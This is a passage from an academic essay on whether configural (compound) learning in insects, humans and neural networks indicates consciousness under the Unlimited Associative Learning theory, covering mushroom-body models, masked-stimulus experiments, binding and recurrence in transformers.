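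Given a choice between the mixture and a new odour, the flies avoided the mixture, though less strongly after five cycles than after one, so they had not come to treat it as an entirely separate smell. A unique cue can explain this. Suppose A and B each have a danger value of 1 and training has so far brought the unique cue to −1.5. The mixture then has a value of 1 + 1 − 1.5 = 0.5, so it is safer than either odour alone but more dangerous than a new odour with a value of 0. Pearce's theory can also produce an intermediate value partway through training, so the result is consistent with both explanations.

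Bronfman and colleagues exclude the roundworm *C. elegans* from UAL partly because nobody had shown configural learning in it by 2016. There is reason for caution here, because nobody had yet shown that fruit flies could solve negative patterning either. The worm has only 302 neurons, but a network needs just one hidden unit to learn XOR, so having few neurons is not in itself an obstacle. The case for excluding the worm would be stronger if it learned about each cue separately but still failed at negative patterning after long, well-spaced training.

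### A random layer followed by a learned one

Peng and Chittka (2017), in *A Simple Computational Model of the Bee Mushroom Body*, asked what a circuit like the bee's could learn without a mechanism specifically for compounds. In a bee, 800–900 projection neurons carry odour information to the mushroom bodies, where they connect to some of the roughly 170,000 Kenyon cells. About 400 output neurons receive input from the Kenyon cells.

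The model has the same overall structure but is much smaller, with only two output neurons. Each Kenyon cell receives input from 5 to 15 projection neurons chosen at random. For any odour, only the 5% of Kenyon cells with the largest total input respond. In real insects, inhibitory feedback probably keeps activity this sparse.

The input for a mixture is the sum of the inputs for its odours, so the projection neurons provide no cue unique to the mixture. Competition between the Kenyon cells creates one. Suppose there are three Kenyon cells and only the one with the most input can respond. Cell 1 has three connections from neurons that respond to odour A, cell 2 has three from neurons that respond to odour B, and cell 3 has two from each group. Cell 1 then responds to A alone, cell 2 to B alone, and cell 3 to the mixture, which gives it four inputs while the other cells get three each.

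| Odour | Input to cell 1 | Input to cell 2 | Input to cell 3 | Cell that responds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| A and B | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

An output neuron can now learn a separate value for each odour and for the mixture by changing only its connections from these cells. Random wiring produced a cell for the compound before any learning.

Competition can even solve negative patterning without a mixture-specific cell. Suppose only two cells can respond at a time, and A activates cells 1 and 2, B activates cells 3 and 4, and the mixture activates cells 1 and 3. Cell 2 therefore responds only to A alone, and cell 4 only to B alone. If cells 2 and 4 have weights of 1 and the others have weights of 0, the output is 1 for A, 1 for B and 0 for the mixture. This illustrates Harris's point that losing elements in a compound can be as useful as gaining them.

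The learning rule is also simple. It depends only on which Kenyon cells are active and what the outcome is, so it does not need a prediction error. Reward weakens the connections from the active cells to one of two output neurons, and the opposite outcome weakens their connections to the other. The difference between the two outputs is the model's preference for the odour.

Peng and Chittka trained 100 simulated bees on each task, in five blocks of four trials. Each block contained A once, B once and the mixture twice. The model learned both kinds of patterning with three sets of inputs, including one based on realistic firing patterns. Peng and Chittka took the model's structure from anatomy and physiology and did not tune it to solve these tasks.

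Their model still learned when the connections into the Kenyon cells could change, but it was slightly worse at patterning than when they stayed fixed. It also did worse at patterning when each Kenyon cell received input from half the projection neurons. Both changes made the model better at generalising to similar odours. Lippl and Stachenfeld found a similar trade-off between learning arbitrary combinations and generalising to new ones.

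The model shows that this kind of circuit is sufficient for patterning, but not that bees use it. It fits Devaud and colleagues' finding about inhibition, since the Kenyon cells need to respond sparsely to keep overlapping odours apart, but Peng and Chittka already knew of that finding, so the model did not predict it. The model also deals only with odours. To learn about a colour and an odour in the same way, it would need Kenyon cells that receive input from both senses, or a later stage where the two could interact.

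Even so, the model makes it hard to argue that patterning requires the architecture Bronfman and colleagues describe. The model sends no predictions down to simpler sensory units and has no memory system separate from its connections. It also does not bind features to objects. Cell 3 would respond the same way whether the two odours came from one flower or from two side by side.

### XOR in a single neuron

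A single neuron may be able to compute XOR without any hidden layer. In *Dendritic action potentials and computation in human layer 2/3 cortical neurons*, Gidon and colleagues (2020) recorded from dendrites, the branches through which a neuron receives most of its input, in living tissue from the human cortex. They found a type of electrical spike that depends on calcium.

An ordinary spike is all-or-none, so input beyond the threshold does not change its size. These calcium spikes were largest when the input just reached the threshold and shrank as the input grew stronger. Suppose one input alone produces a spike of size 1, two together produce one of size 0.3, and the neuron fires if the spike is larger than 0.5. It then fires for either input alone but not for both. The value unit that Dawson discusses solves XOR in the same way, because its activity also falls when its input is too large.

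The researchers built a computer model from their recordings and found that the simulated dendrites could perform XOR (Medical Xpress, 2020). They did not train a living neuron to discriminate between a compound and its parts.

Computing XOR is also much easier than learning it. The dendrite can compute XOR mostly because of the shape of its response, provided each input alone has about the right strength. To learn negative patterning, the neuron would need some way to adjust the inputs until each reached the threshold alone but the two together went well past it. It would also have to learn which inputs mattered because, like the pair unit in the small XOR network, it responds to its total input and not to a particular compound.

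The simulations count against one step in the argument for binding. If sorting inputs non-additively required a unified percept, then a branch of a single neuron would need one. Defenders of the theory would presumably reject that conclusion, and they can argue that the relevant evidence is an animal's ability to learn such discriminations. The mushroom body model is then the more serious challenge, because it learns these discriminations.

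### How much the rest of the cluster helps

Birch and colleagues can reply that their marker is the whole of UAL, whose five features form a "natural cluster". For instance, an animal that recognises a whole pattern from part of it can then learn what else goes with that part, which they count as second-order conditioning. A pattern's value can also change suddenly, as when a predator appears near a food source, so the animal must be able to revise what it has learned.

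This reply works well against the dendrite, which does none of these things. It also has some force against the mushroom body model. To learn across a gap in time, the model would need a trace of an odour that outlasts the odour. For second-order conditioning, it would need a connection that lets a familiar odour stand in for the reward. Both are real additions, but neither would bind an odour and a colour to the same flower.

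A circuit that uses random wiring to learn about compounds needs no extra machinery to meet the requirement that stimuli be novel. The wiring gives the model a response to almost any new mixture, even if neither evolution nor earlier learning has assigned that mixture a meaning.

The insect experiments do not test the whole cluster either. In Mansur and colleagues' experiment, the cue was still present when the sugar arrived, and the flies received shocks while they could smell the odour, so neither experiment required learning across a gap between stimulus and outcome. If the flies' untrained avoidance of the odours counts as a reflex, the odours are also not novel by the theory's definition, which excludes stimuli that already trigger a reflex. Flies and bees may well have all five features, but success at patterning is evidence for only one or two of them.

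Another difficulty arises if compound learning evolved in small steps. In Lotem and Halpern's theory, species differ in how quickly memories of combinations strengthen and fade, and evolution can adjust these rates gradually. If this is right, an animal might fail a patterning test because the trials were too few or too far apart for its memory, even if it had the same basic mechanism as an animal that passed. The full cluster could still mark a major transition, but compound learning alone would not show that the transition was complete.

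So under this reply the theory stands, but the compound criterion is no longer independent evidence of consciousness. The criterion can still help rule animals out, because an animal that could not learn any non-additive compound, even with enough training at suitable intervals, would lack part of UAL. Success might come from unified perception or from a layer of randomly connected cells that compete to respond.

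Researchers could test more of the cluster in bees by adding a gap of a few seconds between the cue and the sugar to Mansur and colleagues' version of negative patterning. They could then test whether the colour or the odour, which each reliably signal sugar when alone, could teach the bees about a new compound. A bee that managed all this would have done more than Peng and Chittka's model can. The researchers would still need an arrangement test with two objects to find out whether the bee had also bound the features together.

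## Whether people learn about compounds they do not consciously perceive

People can report whether they perceive a colour and an odour as one thing, which a bee cannot do even if it has learned that both belong to the same flower. Experimenters can also keep a stimulus out of a person's awareness. Birch and colleagues predict that some simple learning about a stimulus may survive when a person is not aware of it, but that the kinds of learning that make up unlimited associative learning (UAL) will not.

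The most common method is masking, in which a picture or word appears briefly between two meaningless patterns, so that people report seeing only the patterns. The prediction also applies to people with blindsight, who report seeing nothing in part of their visual field but still respond to some of what is there.

| | May survive without awareness | Should disappear without awareness |
|---|---|---|
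| Timing | Learning when cue and outcome overlap (delay conditioning) | Learning across a gap (trace conditioning) |
| Stimuli | Telling simple stimuli apart | Telling new compounds apart |
| Chains | First-order conditioning | Second-order conditioning with compounds |
| Value | Linking a stimulus or action with reward | Quickly revising that link |

The evidence has to come from people because only they can say whether they were aware of a stimulus. With a rat, an experimenter would have to infer awareness from what the rat learned, which assumes the link between awareness and learning that the experiment is meant to test. Birch and colleagues also predict that the brain activity that accompanies conscious perception of a stimulus will accompany its availability for UAL. But researchers disagree about which activity that is, so learning experiments test the link more directly.

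A fair test needs results in both columns of the table, because a strong enough mask prevents all learning. A failure to learn about masked compounds supports the theory only if people can still learn something simpler about stimuli masked in the same way.

There is some evidence for simple learning. Birch describes an experiment by Lipp and colleagues in which people who received a shock after a masked picture, such as one of a wallaby, developed a fearful skin response to it. *Rapid Unconscious Acquisition of Conditioned Fear with Low-Spatial-Frequency but Emotionally Neutral Stimuli* similarly reports that people had stronger skin responses and larger pupils for masked stimuli that predicted something unpleasant than for those that did not. But even simple learning is disputed. *Subliminal influence on preferences* describes six experiments in which pairing briefly shown stimuli with pleasant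 or unpleasant pictures did not change how much people liked the stimuli, although people could identify them slightly better than chance.

### Not seeing the stimulus and not knowing the rule

Someone can see every stimulus clearly and still fail to notice that one predicts another. Many experiments on unconscious learning study this situation, so they don't test the prediction, which is about stimuli that people do not perceive.

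Birch and colleagues cite work by Clark and colleagues for their prediction about timing. *The role of contingency awareness in single-cue human eyeblink conditioning* describes the best-known experiments by Clark and Larry Squire, in which people learned to blink at one stimulus but not another. People whose answers to a later questionnaire showed that they had not noticed the rule still learned when the stimulus overlapped with the outcome, but not when a gap of half a second to a second separated them. This matches the top row of the table, except that these people were aware of the stimuli but not of the rule. In another experiment, many people missed the rule and did not learn to respond differently to the two kinds of stimulus. Telling people the rule greatly increased the difference in their blinking.

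Contextual cueing, which Marvin Chun and Yuhong Jiang described in 1998, has the same limitation. People search for a letter T among Ls, and some of the layouts repeat. They become faster at searching the repeated layouts, even though they later cannot tell those layouts from new ones. The letters are in plain view throughout the search, and people are unaware only that they have seen the layout before. This weakens the evidence for unconscious compound learning, even though a layout is a much richer compound than a tone with a light.

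Knowing the rule may still affect how people learn about compounds. In *Being in the Know*, James Schmidt and Jan De Houwer found that one cue overshadowed another only when they had told people how the cues and responses were related. Again, people could see the cues.

### Linking a sound to a sight

Scott, Samaha and colleagues, in *Prevailing theories of consciousness are challenged by novel cross-modal associations*, came closer to testing the prediction. They first found a volume and a display time at which each person reported being unable to make out the words. The person then responded to arrows on a screen while a barely audible name came just before a faint, masked word, such as "Mike" before "pianist" or "Paul" before "accountant". Each pair appeared twice.

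Immediately afterwards, the person clearly heard one of the two names and then had to classify one of the two professions as creative or uncreative as fast as possible. If people had not learned which name went with which profession, their responses should not depend on whether the name had originally been paired with that profession.

Scott and colleagues ran five versions, each with 60 volunteers. They reported a Bayes factor for each, which compares how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit no effect. By convention, a value above 3 is substantial evidence for an effect, one below 1/3 is substantial evidence against it, and anything in between is inconclusive.

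| First stimulus | Second stimulus | Perceptible? | People analysed | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken name | Spoken profession | No | 58 | 6.89 |
| Written name | Written profession | No | 55 | 5.86 |
| Spoken name | Written profession | No | 60 | 6.27 |
| Spoken name | Written profession | Yes | 57 | 0.66 |
| Four tones | Row of symbols | No | 52 | 2.05 |

People were unexpectedly slower when the name was the profession's original partner, by about 14 milliseconds in the first experiment. Scott and colleagues suggest that the name prepared a response, which people then had to suppress while they waited for the profession. This explanation is plausible, because similar slowing occurs in other experiments with long delays and the slowing here appeared in all four versions with imperceptible stimuli. But they had planned to count a difference in either direction as learning.

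Another reason for doubt is that nobody has shown in this task that conscious learning produces the slowing that is supposed to reveal unconscious learning. When the words were perceptible, Scott and colleagues expected a larger effect but found no clear effect. People responded faster than in the imperceptible version but made more errors (12.5% compared with 8.0%), perhaps because they were trying to guess the answer from the name.

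Both names and both professions appeared on every trial, so people had to register which name went with which profession, not just which words were present, as in the rearrangement tests of binding. But they could have done this by learning a separate link from each name to the word that followed it. The task did not require them to learn that a combination meant something different from the sum of its parts, and it involved no reward or punishment.

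Birch accepts that the experiment may show learning about compound and novel stimuli, the first two components of unlimited associative learning (UAL), without awareness. That conclusion relies on the weakest reading of "compound". The names and professions were familiar words, so the tones and symbols were a better test of novelty, but they gave the weakest result, and people had already practised classifying the symbols when they were clearly visible.

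Birch's main reply in 2019 was that no experiment had shown second-order conditioning with such stimuli. Work by Katharina Henke and colleagues comes close to showing a chain of associations. *Relational Memory Is Evident in Eye Movement Behavior* describes how they showed people word pairs that they could not consciously perceive, such as "bicycle–rain" and "rain–pen". People were then more likely to judge that "bicycle" and "pen" were related. This chain has two links, but the words were familiar and neither link involved anything good or bad.

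More recent experiments, which did not test learning, have had conflicting results on how much people can combine without awareness. *Unconscious multisensory integration* (2024) found that people's behaviour and brain activity differed when an imperceptible touch and an imperceptible visual stimulus came together rather than separately, though the sample was small. *Object relations are processed with, but not without, awareness* (2025) reports five experiments with masked pairs of related or unrelated objects. People's responses and brain activity depended on whether the objects were related when they could see the pairs, but there was no convincing sign of either effect when they could not. These relations were already familiar, so the result makes it more surprising that people could learn new ones without awareness.

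### Choosing between masked symbols

Instrumental learning is closer to what the theory describes because it involves reward and action. Pessiglione and colleagues (2008) reported in *Subliminal Instrumental Conditioning Demonstrated in the Human Brain* that people could learn from masked cues which choices won or lost money. Mastropasqua and Turatto (2015) also found such learning in *Attention is necessary for subliminal instrumental conditioning*, but only when people attended to the place where the cue appeared.

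Later attempts have mostly failed. Skora, Livermore and colleagues (2020), in *Feasibility of unconscious instrumental conditioning*, preregistered a replication of the 2008 experiment and found evidence that people had not learned. Skora, Yeomans and colleagues (2021), in *Evidence that instrumental conditioning requires conscious awareness in humans*, found no learning whether the cue and outcome were separated by a gap or overlapped.

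Skora, Scott and Jocham (2024), in *Stimulus awareness is necessary for both instrumental learning and instrumental responding*, trained people on pairs of unfamiliar symbols. After one symbol in each pair, pressing a key earned a token and not pressing lost one. After the other symbol, these outcomes were reversed. Each person had 70 trials with one pair in plain view and 70 with another pair that was masked. After every masked trial, people judged whether the symbol was symmetrical and said whether they had any confidence in their answer. Skora and colleagues discarded trials in which people answered correctly and with confidence.

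The measure of learning was d′, which is 0 when people respond to both symbols in the same way and rises as they tell them apart. Among the 25 people in the analysis, d′ averaged 2.90 for visible symbols and 0.03 for masked ones. The Bayes factor for learning about masked symbols was 0.06, which is strong evidence against such learning.

This fits the theory, because people had to connect the symbol with an outcome that came after the symbol had disappeared. But the 2021 experiment found no learning even when cue and outcome overlapped, so awareness may be necessary for learning simpler than UAL, a possibility Birch raised in 2019. If so, people would also fail to learn about masked compounds, but not because they were compounds.

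The second half of the 2024 experiment makes the result harder to interpret. When Skora and colleagues masked symbols that people had already learned about in plain view, people chose no better than chance (d′ = −0.26). Masking may therefore have prevented people from using the symbols at all, in which case the experiment provides little evidence about learning in particular.

Ryan Scott worked on both the name-and-profession experiments and the masked-symbol experiments, which used similar methods to find each person's threshold. Skora and colleagues suggest that people can associate two stimuli without awareness but need awareness to choose an action. On that view, the need for awareness does not depend on whether the stimulus is a compound.

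### Binding without awareness

The theory's argument about compounds depends on binding, which researchers can study without asking people to learn anything. In *Consciousness is not necessary for visual feature binding*, Keizer, Hommel and Lamme (2015) showed people masked striped patches and measured whether the combination of a patch's tilt and location affected later responses. They found that people bound the two features automatically, even when they were unaware of the patch.

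Tilt and location are probably the easiest features to bind, since cells early in the visual system respond to a particular tilt at a particular place. The experiment shows that some binding can happen without awareness, but binding a colour to a shape or an odour may need more processing.

Studies of people with Balint's syndrome suggest that the visual system can bind colour to form without awareness. One man with damage on both sides of the brain, where the parietal and occipital lobes meet, saw two words, one of them coloured. He could only guess which word was coloured, but his reaction times showed that his visual system had bound the colour to the correct word. Another patient, G.K., also showed correct binding in an indirect test but performed at chance when asked directly.

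This differs from the unawareness caused by masking, because a patient may be aware of the colour and the words but not of how they go together. It is in some ways a bigger problem for the theory, because the brain has combined the features without producing the unified percept that is supposed to accompany binding. But neither patient's results show that he could use the pairing to learn what a new compound meant.

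*The Neuropsychology of Feature Binding and Conscious Perception* reports that some people whose visual cortex no longer supports conscious sight can still join lines and angles into shapes and group nearby elements. The article argues that this does not show binding is unrelated to consciousness, because there seem to be several kinds of binding and only some may occur without awareness.

Birch and colleagues can accept some kinds of unconscious binding, since binding is only one of their eight hallmarks. But if the kind of binding that compound learning requires can occur without awareness, compound learning is weaker evidence of a unified conscious percept.

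### How to tell whether someone was unaware

Experimenters can define unawareness by a subjective threshold, at which people believe they are guessing, or an objective threshold, at which their guesses are no better than chance. Someone with a vague impression of a word may say "guess" because they lack confidence, so people who meet the subjective criterion may still be partly aware of the word. An objective threshold usually requires a weaker stimulus, which may prevent unconscious learning as well as conscious perception.

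Scott and colleagues used subjective thresholds because they were testing global workspace theory, which treats information as conscious if people can report it. These thresholds also suit Birch and colleagues' prediction, which relies on reports too. But in the experiment that combined hearing and sight, the masked words stayed on the screen for an average of 178 milliseconds, so people may have been partly aware of them. When Scott and colleagues also discarded trials on which people only thought they had perceived a word, the Bayes factor for this experiment stayed above 6, while the one for the purely visual experiment fell from 5.86 to 2.47.

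Awareness tests can also be too short to detect what people know. Suppose that people can recognise repeated layouts well enough to be right 60% of the time, and that each answers 24 yes-or-no questions. Only about one in five will get the 17 correct answers needed to show that they are doing better than chance. About one in five will get 12 or fewer and seem to know nothing.

If an experimenter then selects the low scorers and finds that they learned, the learning will look unconscious even though they were as aware as everyone else. *Unaware Attitude Formation in the Surveillance Task* (Kurdi, Hussey and colleagues, 2022) re-examined an experiment that depends on this kind of selection. People see pairs of stimuli while doing another task, and researchers infer unaware learning if preferences still change in those who cannot report the pairings. Here too, people can see the stimuli, so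 the experiment concerns awareness of the pairing.

Some researchers reply that people may pass an awareness test by using unconscious knowledge. *Learning to suppress a distractor may not be unconscious* accepts that this is possible but notes that, if so, the test cannot show whether learning was unconscious.

Selecting people after the fact tends to create false evidence of unconscious learning, so it casts more doubt on positive results than on negative ones. It probably does not explain Scott and colleagues' result with spoken names and written professions, where they excluded no participants and only 0.6% of trials for awareness. For the tones and symbols, they excluded five people and 6.3% of trials. In 2024, Skora and colleagues excluded 12 of 38 participants for being aware too often, and still found no learning in the others.

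### Results that would count against the theory

A direct test could use masked shapes in a biconditional discrimination. Reward would follow a red square or a blue circle, but not a red circle or a blue square. Another group would learn a simple discrimination with the same shapes and masks, in which only colour predicted reward. The experimenters would check awareness of the shapes on every trial, and train people on both tasks with visible shapes to measure how much harder the combinations are to learn than colour alone.

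If people learned about the colours but not the combinations, and the extra difficulty could not explain the difference, that would be strong evidence for the theory. If they learned neither, we could conclude little about compounds. If they learned both, Birch and colleagues' prediction about compounds would be wrong.

Defenders of the theory could still claim that UAL as a whole requires awareness. Refuting this would require showing that people can learn about new masked compounds across a gap in time, use what they have learned to learn about further compounds, and quickly revise it when the outcomes change. Even then, a weaker version of the theory could be true. Birch suggests that awareness might make UAL faster or more reliable without being necessary, and *The search for invertebrate consciousness* makes a similar suggestion about learning across the senses. In that case, UAL in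 an animal would make consciousness more likely but would not guarantee it.

Unconscious learning may also be limited mainly by how far apart stimuli are, and little by whether they form a compound. *Windows of Integration Hypothesis Revisited* (Hirschhorn, Kahane and colleagues, 2021) discusses the idea that awareness lets people combine information over longer times, greater distances and wider differences in meaning. On this view, people might learn about a masked compound whose parts were close together, but fail to learn about two simple stimuli that were far apart. Experimenters could distinguish this idea from the UAL theory by varying the distance between the parts independently of whether the task requires learning a combination.

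A person who learned about masked compounds would still be conscious, so even a clear positive result would not show UAL in an unconscious creature. But Birch and colleagues base their prediction on the claim that UAL and conscious experience depend on the same mechanisms. If UAL could occur with a stimulus that the person did not experience, they would need another reason to think that an animal capable of UAL must be conscious.

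## Whether a network's compound perception is the right kind

Experimenters can ask a person whether they saw a masked shape, but a network's answer to the same question would mean little. A language model learns from human writing, so it can describe seeing a red square whether or not it experiences anything. A case for consciousness in a network has to rest on other evidence, and compound learning is one candidate. An argument from compound learning to consciousness needs four premises:

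1. Some deep networks learn configural discriminations between novel compounds.
2. Such learning requires the network to bind features in one representation.
3. This binding is the unity found in conscious perception.
4. What marks consciousness in evolved animals also marks it in systems that people build.

Ginsburg and Jablonka do not make this argument. They treat UAL as a whole as the marker of consciousness, and they have reservations about applying it to machines. But anyone who used compound learning the way their theory does to conclude that a network is conscious would have to defend something like all four premises.

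### Whether networks learn about new compounds

Networks with a hidden layer can learn to solve problems that can't be solved by adding up the effects of the separate parts. The main objection is that the evidence comes from artificial problems such as XOR and parity, not from controlled patterning experiments with images. It is also hard to guarantee that a combination is new to a network trained on hundreds of millions of pictures.

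The objection about novelty has a fairly good answer, because a stimulus is novel in the theory's sense as long as it has no built-in or learned meaning. An experimenter can generate new textures and outlines and check before training that the network predicts the same reward for all of them. Small networks can learn arbitrary pairs of features, so it would be surprising if a large image network could not, but the first premise is still a prediction for images.

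What counts as the learner is less clear. During training, a separate program calculates the errors and changes the weights, which usually stay fixed afterwards. A language model with fixed weights can pick up a new association from its input, but it keeps the association only while that text remains available. An animal with unlimited associative learning (UAL) keeps what it learns and builds on it. The network together with its training program therefore resembles the animal most closely, and the finished network may only be applying what that larger system learned.

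### Whether the learning requires binding

The second premise is false if binding means representing which features belong to the same object. The simulated bee circuit learns negative patterning without representing which flower each odour came from.

A defender could limit the premise to tasks that depend on arrangement, such as distinguishing a red square beside a blue circle from a red circle beside a blue square. A network that succeeds must carry some information about the pairing, because no later stage can distinguish two scenes that produce identical activity. But that information does not have to be in "one representation". In DINOv2, the vision transformer that Huang and colleagues studied, most of it was spread over the patches of the image.

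Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka, who developed the theory, also state the premise more cautiously than the argument needs. Their 2021 paper *The learning-consciousness connection* responds to the philosopher Carlos Montemayor, who thinks that a set of attentional skills explains UAL. The paper argues that attention alone does not let an animal discriminate between new compounds, and that this perceptual ability "may well depend" on the integrative processing that some theories link to consciousness. That is a reasonable conjecture about animals, but the argument about networks works only if the ability requires that processing.

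A further problem is that "binding" must mean the same thing in the second and third premises. If it means only that signals about two features meet and affect the response, compound learning does require it, but that hardly amounts to the unity of conscious perception. If it means that the features appear together in experience, the third premise is trivially true, but there is no evidence that learning requires binding of this kind. The argument works only if an intermediate meaning makes both premises true.

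### Four kinds of unity

Philosophers have distinguished several kinds of unity that can be confused when they are all called "binding". Bayne and Chalmers (2003), in *What is the Unity of Consciousness?*, call two experiences objectually unified when a person experiences them as directed at the same object, such as experiences of a book's redness and rectangular shape. The object need not exist, since someone can hallucinate a red book. Two experiences of one object can also lack this unity. For example, a person might see a car but, because of an odd echo, hear its engine as a noise behind them.

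Bayne and Chalmers also separate access from experience. Two states are access-unified when the person can use their contents together, for instance to report a red square as well as red and a square separately. Two states are phenomenally unified when there is something it is like to be in both at once. Bayne and Chalmers think that access and experience nearly always occur together in people but are different things. They connect each kind of unity with a binding problem. For access unity, it is the engineering problem of how separate pieces of information come to guide behaviour together, and for phenomenal unity, it is the problem of how a person comes to experience a single object.

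For networks, it helps to divide the engineering side further, which gives four kinds of unity:

| Kind of unity | What it involves | Evidence in networks |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunctive unit | A unit responds to a combination more than its responses to the parts would predict | Clear, even in networks with one or two hidden units |
| Object representation | The network's activity carries information about which features belong to which object | Good for some vision and language models, though errors increase in crowded scenes |
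| Availability of the whole | Memory, value and action can all use the bound object | Partial: some models use the pairing to answer questions |
| Unity of experience | There is something it is like to perceive the features together | None, and no agreed test |

A network can have one kind of compound perception without the next. For example, a unit that responds to a pair of inputs can help a network solve XOR, but it does not represent objects. CLIP seems to have something like an object representation, but often cannot use it to choose a caption.

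Experiments that swapped position signals showed that the pairing controls at least one kind of report in Qwen2-VL. But those experiments tested answers about a picture still in the model's input. They did not test whether the same bound representation also guides the model's later recall, reward predictions and actions.

Even objectual unity is narrower than what philosophers usually mean by the unity of consciousness. Someone who hears a bird singing while feeling a pain in the shoulder does not experience the song and the pain as one object, yet both seem to belong to one overall experience. Bayne and Chalmers call this subsumptive unity. In 2020, Birch and colleagues placed these two kinds of unity under different hallmarks, listing the experience of a blue box under binding and the combined experience of sights, smells, sounds, emotions and memories under global accessibility.

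A person can hear a tone and see a light in one overall experience without taking them to be one object. Negative patterning with these cues therefore does not test objectual unity, even in people who are conscious of both. A coloured shape is a better test, but only of the unity of that object.

In *The Extra Ingredient* (2021), Brown, LeDoux and Rosenthal reject any link between binding and consciousness, arguing that binding probably occurs in most unconscious perception as well. They point out that the visual system combines motion and contrast before a person consciously perceives what a moving object is. This example is not decisive, because the person might already consciously see that something is moving. The patients with Balint's syndrome are better evidence, because they showed signs of correct binding that they could not report.

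In their 2021 reply to critics, Birch and colleagues say they know of no evidence that people can perform all of UAL unconsciously. They cite experiments suggesting that even some parts of it need awareness, including one by Travers, Frith and Shea on quickly learning that a cue's meaning has reversed. They call the evidence inconclusive but mostly supportive. Their reply defends UAL as a package, but the third premise is about binding alone. A system could bind features unconsciously even if it needed consciousness to learn across a gap in time.

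Learning can also accompany consciousness without happening because of it. Gottlieb (2024), in *Unlimited Associative Learning and the Theory-Light Approach to Non-human Consciousness*, notes that a conscious state may cause behaviour through a property other than its being conscious. Suppose that showing a shape for longer makes people aware of it and also gives the visual system a stronger signal. If they then learn about the shape, the stronger signal might explain why, and a network could have an equally strong signal without any awareness.

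One could defend the third premise by denying that there is a separate unity of experience to explain. In *Phenomenology and the unity of consciousness*, Peebles (2021) argues that access unity, together with the way perception presents objects and space, accounts for the unity of consciousness. If so, a network with full access to a bound object would have the relevant kind of unity. This would not settle whether the network was conscious of the object, because explaining what unifies conscious states does not by itself show which systems have them.

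### Whether binding needs feedback

In a feedforward network, signals travel only from earlier stages to later ones, while feedback, also called recurrence or re-entry, lets later stages change the activity of earlier ones. The brain has extensive feedback, and every version of the UAL model includes it. If the right kind of binding needs feedback, a network that sorts compounds in one forward pass doesn't have that kind of binding, however well it performs.

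Bronfman and colleagues argued in 2016 that back-and-forth signals give a percept "temporal thickness" because they take longer than a single forward pass. The same signals could hold a compound in working memory after it has gone, which would help an animal learn across a gap in time.

The authors have been less consistent about what the feedback does. In 2016, they said that the coding behind UAL had to be predictive. In their 2021 reply, they described the architecture as compatible with predictive processing but not committed to it. In 2025, Jablonka and Ginsburg called predictive coding "mandatory". All three versions include the two-way connections.

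The trouble with inferring feedback from learning is that a feedforward network can imitate a network with feedback. Take a unit that receives its own previous activity as an input:

h(t) = relu(x(t) + 0.5 · h(t − 1))

Here x(t) is 1 if a cue is present at step t and 0 otherwise, and h(t) is the unit's activity. If the cue appears only at the first step, the activity is 1, then 0.5, then 0.25. This fading trace could link the cue to food that arrives at the third step.

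Three units in a row, one for each step, can replace the single unit. The first receives x(1), the second receives x(2) and half the first unit's activity, and the third receives x(3) and half the second's. Their activities are also 1, 0.5 and 0.25, so they give the same output without a loop. However, 1,000 units that interact for 100 steps would become 100,000 units. A feedforward network can imitate a recurrent one in this way on any test of fixed length.

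Adrien Doerig, Aaron Schurger and Michael Herzog used this possibility in 2019 to criticise integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how strongly a system's parts are integrated through their effects on each other. A purely feedforward system scores zero on the theory's measure, even if it behaves exactly like a system with a high score. In their 2021 reply, Birch and colleagues accept that a feedforward system could in theory have UAL, but say there is no reason to think one could realistically have evolved.

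This is a sensible answer for animals, since a brain that had to use new neurons for every moment would be very wasteful. But an engineer can build such a system anyway, so success at UAL tasks is evidence of feedback only when the learner evolved.

Victor Lamme's local recurrence theory gives feedback a more direct role in consciousness. Schwitzgebel (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, explains that on this theory, cells for colour and cells for shape in the visual cortex influence each other until they produce a unified experience of a red square. He suggests that feedback may matter because it produces unity. Another process that produced the same unity should then work just as well, unless feedback matters for its own sake.

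In one forward pass, the vision transformer DINOv2 preserves most of the information about which colour goes with which shape. This is evidence that binding in the weaker sense does not need feedback. But DINOv2 may do this largely by using location, so feedback might still be necessary for binding in harder scenes or with fewer units.

Attention layers serve some of the functions that feedback might serve. In each layer, a patch's representation can draw on information from every other patch, so the representation of a patch showing part of a red edge can come to include that the patch belongs to a square. Repeating this over many layers resembles many rounds of interaction between parts of the visual cortex. It also resembles the row of copied units, except that a transformer's layers usually have different weights. But a later layer never changes what an earlier layer computed, so attention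 provides interaction between parts of a scene without feedback between levels.

A language model has a real loop when it writes an answer. It produces one word or word fragment at a time, and each becomes part of the input for the next step, so the last layer's output can affect the first layer. The model can also reuse stored activity from earlier words, but in a standard transformer each layer uses only what the same layer stored. The written word is therefore the only route from later layers back to earlier ones. A choice among 100,000 possible words carries at most about 17 bits, while the activity that produced it consists of thousands of numbers.

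This narrow loop can still help with binding, and may explain why the small models that listed objects one at a time did better on crowded pictures. The loop changes what the model does next with the picture, but it need not revise the model's representation of the picture, because in the usual design the image network runs once, before the model writes anything.

Researchers therefore disagree about whether current models have the kind of recurrence that matters, partly because they disagree about why it matters. Dror, Bergerbest and Salti (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness*, report that David Chalmers thought in 2023 that language models probably lacked enough recurrence and global availability, though he saw no barrier in principle to building them in. For integrated information theory, adding loops to the program would not be enough.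 Schwitzgebel explains that the theory applies to the physical computer, whose components mostly work separately. Under the theory, some of the components would have at most a little consciousness, and the system as a whole would have none.

Feedback alone is also a poor sign of consciousness, because it is common. Schwitzgebel asks whether running a program with a loop is enough to make his laptop conscious. Very simple programs seem to meet the conditions that many theories set for consciousness, which he calls the problem of minimal instantiation. The same problem applies to binding, since a network with one hidden unit can respond to a combination of features.

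### Whether a marker for animals works for machines

Ginsburg and Jablonka have never claimed that UAL would be enough for consciousness in a machine. When they and Bronfman called it sufficient for minimal consciousness in 2016, they limited the claim to evolved systems, because an artificial system might manage the learning without the hormones, immune system and electrical fields that help to unify an animal's body. They compared the case to a computer program that copies and mutates long strings of digits, which has unlimited heredity even though the chips it runs on are not alive.

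In 2020, Birch and colleagues distinguished original from derived forms of UAL. They accepted that people might design a system that has UAL but lacks the hallmarks of consciousness. They argued that such a system would not be a counterexample, because it would owe its existence to conscious designers. UAL could still be a reliable sign that consciousness had evolved somewhere in the history that led to the machine.

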